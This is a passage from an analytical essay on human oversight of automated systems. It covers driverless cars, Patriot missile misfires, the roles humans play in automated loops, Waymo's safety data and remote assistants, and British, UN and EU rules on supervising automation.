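They also reject supervised driving as a step toward full autonomy. They argue that an ordinary person overseeing a car that is 99.9% reliable will soon stop paying attention, and that a car that forces its owner to pay attention offers little the owner would want. The road studies largely support the first claim. The second looks wrong in 2026, because manufacturers are selling hands-free cars whose drivers must keep watching the road.

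Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing driverless cars with compulsory vaccination. They argue that if certain conditions hold, driving would become impermissible and governments could justifiably ban the production and sale of new standard cars.

The comparison with drunk driving depends on how much safer the machine is than a human driver. Society lets people drive old cars with poor brakes, and it could lower speed limits but often doesn't. If the machine were only 5% safer, a human driver would resemble the owner of an old car more than a drunk. Sparrow and Howard consider a related objection, that the public has never demanded compulsory speed limiters, which would also save many lives. They reply that a limiter restricts drivers, while a driverless car frees them from a chore. That may explain why people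 would buy the car, but a ban on driving would still be a restriction, and many people enjoy driving.

A self-driving car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers, because a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes. A careful driver could then defend driving herself by saying, truthfully, that she endangers others less than the software would. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to move quickly from matching the average driver to matching the best one. If they are right, her defence will be sound only for a short time.

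Because people keep cars for about a decade, Sparrow and Howard think it more realistic to ban manual controls in new cars, or manual driving in cars that can drive themselves, than to ban all manual driving. These narrower bans would also be less unfair to people who can't afford a driverless car and so have no safer way to drive.

Sparrow's position on cars is hard to reconcile with his position on weapons. In 2007 he argued that programmers could not fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon chose to do. In the later paper, he and Howard hold the engineers responsible, "ethically if not legally", for all the accidents their software is involved in. Responsibility may matter more in war than on the road, because soldiers kill on purpose and a just war therefore needs someone to answer for each killing, but that doesn't explain why engineers can bear it in one case and not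 in the other.

### A few seconds to veto a missile

Air-defence systems have had a human in or on the loop for decades, often with very little time to act. The American Patriot system's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that the crew has only a few seconds to do so.

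During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements brought down friendly aircraft, killing three people. In one of them, the software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic request to identify itself, and the crew fired on the decision of a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training. The army had trusted the automatic mode so much that it had reduced its crews' training and experience.

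Eleven engagements are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a nominal veto can add little. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on such systems for more than 35 years, led the army's efforts to improve the vigilance of Patriot crews after these losses. Breaking Defense quotes him as saying that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

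More time to review a decision would help, but it might not be enough. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that people should normally have at least five seconds to review a lethal decision. The Iranian crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people, had about ten seconds. According to Bode and Watts, the crew had been told to expect cruise missiles and could not reach their superiors for authorisation. ARI also exempts the interception of incoming fire, where physics limits the time available. This exemption is sensible for a real missile, but the Patriot crew believed the Tornado was one. An exemption that depends on the machine's classification removes the human check that could catch a misclassification.

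Bode and Watts conclude that human control over such systems has become meaningless in some situations. They want international law to require that operators understand the situation, how the system selects targets and where it is weak, and that they can question its assessment. Unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who allow a system to track the reasons of its designers, they regard what happens at the moment of use as decisive. If their conditions are right, a crew with a few seconds and one screen will often fail to meet them, however well trained it is.

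Removing the crew would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had already misclassified it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes brittleness and opacity as design problems that are largely determined by the time a weapon reaches its operators, and *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise traces the Patriot losses to the way the military buys and develops software. After the two losses, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the air force before firing. According to one assessment, this extra human check took the system out of the fight, because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond.

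### What the human is there to do

Governments often require human oversight without checking that people can provide it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green finds that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors avoid answering for them.

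Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public then review the case before the agency goes ahead. He does not conclude that people should stop overseeing algorithms. He writes about government decisions, such as who gets benefits, so his evidence cannot show how well a driver supervises a car. But his burden of proof easily applies to cars too, and it is much the same as the duty that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks place on enablers.

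In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often fail because they never decide what the human is for. They distinguish nine roles, which the right-hand column applies to cars.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Possible example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right the machine's errors or biases | Steer when the software loses the lane line |
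| Resilience | Step in or stop the system when it breaks down | Stop the car after a computer failure |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explain to a passenger why the service refused a trip |
| Dignitary | Protect people from being treated as objects | Hear an appeal from a banned passenger |
| Accountability | Answer for what happens | Be liable for a crash |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Sit at the wheel to reassure the public |
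| Friction | Slow the machine down | Confirm each lane change |
| Warm body | Keep a job | Remain employed in a self-driving lorry |
| Interface | Help others use the system | Help a passenger set the destination |

These roles call for different abilities. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the outcome in time. To justify a decision, they must understand it but don't need to be able to change it. To absorb liability, they only have to be present. A driver with one second to react can therefore absorb liability while being unable to correct errors, which is how a moral crumple zone arises. Crootof and colleagues add that people may defend one role by talking about another. For example, a trade union that wants to save drivers' jobs has an incentive to say that drivers are needed for safety, which may be true but needs its own evidence.

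The usual mistake in adding a human to an automated system has been called the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator notices that software is inflexible and people are flexible, and adds a person. But the combination can just as easily be as slow as a human and as rigid as a machine. Putting someone in charge of the exceptions also changes their job, because they now have to notice when one occurs.

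Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud provides evidence for both sides. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, and 44% were wrong when a person had reviewed them. The two sets of cases may have differed, so human review may not explain the whole difference. Review probably still spared many innocent people, but a 44% error rate is dreadful.

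### Repairing the loop

A bad loop can be a reason to improve the loop instead of removing the human. Crootof and colleagues find three American models for improving loops. They take no side on whether people should delegate decisions to machines, and admit that they generally can't agree with each other about it.

Railway rules are the most detailed. Designers of systems that automatically stop trains must keep the driver involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, warn the driver early enough to act, and explain what the automation is doing and why. The rules also cover the number of colours on the display. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience. If Boeing had publicly recorded its four-second assumption about MCAS, pilots and regulators could have challenged it before the first crash.

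Nuclear regulators took a more general approach after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators there uncovered the core by mistake, but one instrument had shown an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. Certain applicants to build a reactor must now submit a control room design that reflects the state of the art in human factors. Guidelines cover the details.

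The third model suits cars best because users of medical devices, like drivers, vary widely and may have had little training. Makers of certain devices must test whether the design and labelling let the intended users operate them effectively. A comparable rule for lane centring would require carmakers to show that ordinary owners, rather than company test drivers, can catch the errors the design leaves to them.

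Warning people to distrust a machine isn't enough to keep them in control of it. The captain of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* knew that its new navigation system was prone to errors, so he used it in a backup manual mode. He didn't know that this mode switched off safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. In 2017 the ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also finds that interfaces can lead even highly trained pilots to trust automation too much.

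However, better design cannot give people more time than the situation allows. Crootof and colleagues accept that when a reaction must be very fast, letting the machine fail safely by itself may be safer than handing control back. On the worn bend, an earlier alarm or shared control could help the driver. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, the realistic options are a car that brakes by itself or a driver who was already paying attention.

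### Leaving out the middle

Google stopped working on a car that its customers would have to supervise, and aimed for one that needed no driver, after trying out prototypes on its own staff. In 2012 it lent cars that could drive themselves on motorways to employees outside the project, who promised to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them. At 65 mph, one turned round to search the back seat for a phone charger. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, the company's driverless-car business, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up or fallen asleep. Sparrow and Howard also recommend aiming for cars that need no driver.

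The trial was small and Google also had commercial reasons for its choice, but the later road studies found the same kind of behaviour in ordinary owners. By skipping the intermediate stage of automation, Google moved the task of supervision from customers to paid test drivers, who spent years watching the prototypes before the company took them out of the car. Trained staff may supervise better, as Sparrow and Howard suggest, but the crash in Tempe shows that they don't always.

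Waymo's driverless cars have had good results so far. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the company's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. One of the researchers, Trent Victor, had earlier led the Volvo experiments in which attentive drivers crashed.

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
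|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or worse | 85% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% fewer |

This comparison avoids the worst problem with the figures for Autopilot, because no driver takes over when the road gets difficult. It also adjusts for where the cars drive. Other differences remain, since Waymo decides when to suspend its service and maintains every car itself. The distance driven is also too short to show much about deaths. At the American average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only 0.7 deaths in that distance.

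An 85% reduction means that human drivers had between six and seven times as many serious crashes per mile. American studies have estimated that a driver at the 0.08% alcohol limit has roughly three to four times the crash risk of a sober one, so the comparison with drunk driving no longer seems absurd on Waymo's streets. But the human average includes drunk, tired and very young drivers, so a sober, careful driver's crash rate must be much closer to Waymo's.

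These figures also do not show that carmakers should take the driver out of a Level 2 car. They compare people driving alone with Waymo's cars, which have many more sensors than a Level 2 car and operate only in restricted areas. Nobody has published a comparison of the same Waymo cars with and without a supervisor on board.

A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Sparrow and Howard had pointed out that cars running the same software in effect have the same driver. A software mistake therefore affects the whole fleet, although a single update can also correct it in every car.

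### Operators in another building

Driverless taxis still have human helpers. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked road, it can send a question and camera images to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car's software determines whether and how to follow the advice. In early 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

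Sparrow and Howard doubted in 2017 that remote operators could rescue a car in an emergency. They argued that a remote operator would know even less about the situation than someone in the car, and would have many cars to look after. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Waymo's arrangement, because the car has to avoid collisions by itself and can wait for the remote assistant's answer. The assistant closes a gap in judgement rather than reaction time. A wrong answer can still do harm if the software relies on it, for instance if the assistant overlooks a closed lane or a flashing signal.

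The bigger weakness is that many cars may need help at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as all-way stops, but some requested confirmation from an assistant first. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in the road and added to the congestion. One assistant for 43 cars is enough if the cars need help independently, but a power cut, a flood or a flawed update can affect many of them together. The company therefore has to plan its staffing, or the cars' behaviour without help, for peak demand.

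These assistants don't fit neatly into the usual categories because they are in the loop for one decision and out of it for the rest of the trip. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also uses the term "human in command" for people who determine how a system works at a high level. The term fits the managers who decide where the taxis run and how many assistants to hire. Their decisions probably affect safety more than any single answer from an assistant.

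### Who must close the gap in law

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government may authorise a car that can travel this way safely and legally, and a company must then take responsibility for how it drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver.

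Some authorised cars will need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is fit to drive but need not watch the road. If the user has to take over, the car must issue a transition demand. It must then keep driving safely for long enough to let the user prepare and take over, and deal safely with a user who fails to respond. While the car drives itself, the user cannot be guilty of offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. This immunity ends when the time for taking over runs out.

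The 2024 Act largely follows the advice of the British Law Commissions, which concluded that nobody should rely on the user to react to anything except a transition request. This approach is less demanding than SAE International's Level 3, under which the user is expected to notice a burst tyre. It also meets Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection to blaming people who had no real chance to intervene, provided the time allowed is long enough for slow users. A 2018 Act requires the insurer to compensate victims when a car was driving itself and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. In June 2025 the government said it expected to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

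United Nations Regulation 157 sets technical conditions for approving cars with automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. When it came into force in January 2021, it allowed such systems only up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. After a transition demand, it makes the demand more insistent within 4 seconds and must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds.

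In an emergency the regulation doesn't rely on the driver at all. Its original text required the car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in whenever the time to collision at that moment exceeds

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a difference of 20 km/h this is 0.8 seconds, far less than most people would need to take over. The manufacturer therefore has to close the fast part of the gap with the machine and may leave only the slow part to the driver. The rule remains in force, but with BMW and Mercedes-Benz retreating from Level 3, few new cars make use of it.

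Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it, and they should remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft for not requiring user organisations to train their overseers or give them authority. Article 26 of the final Act now requires these organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act still does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

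Article 14 has little direct force for cars and aircraft. The Act leaves them to their own safety laws and requires the Commission only to take the Act's standards into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws. High-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

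None of the three laws does much to help the driver on the worn bend. A Level 2 car needs someone to monitor it, so it cannot count as self-driving under the British Act, and its driver gets no immunity. Regulation 157 does not cover the car either. Regulation 171 does, in the countries that apply it.
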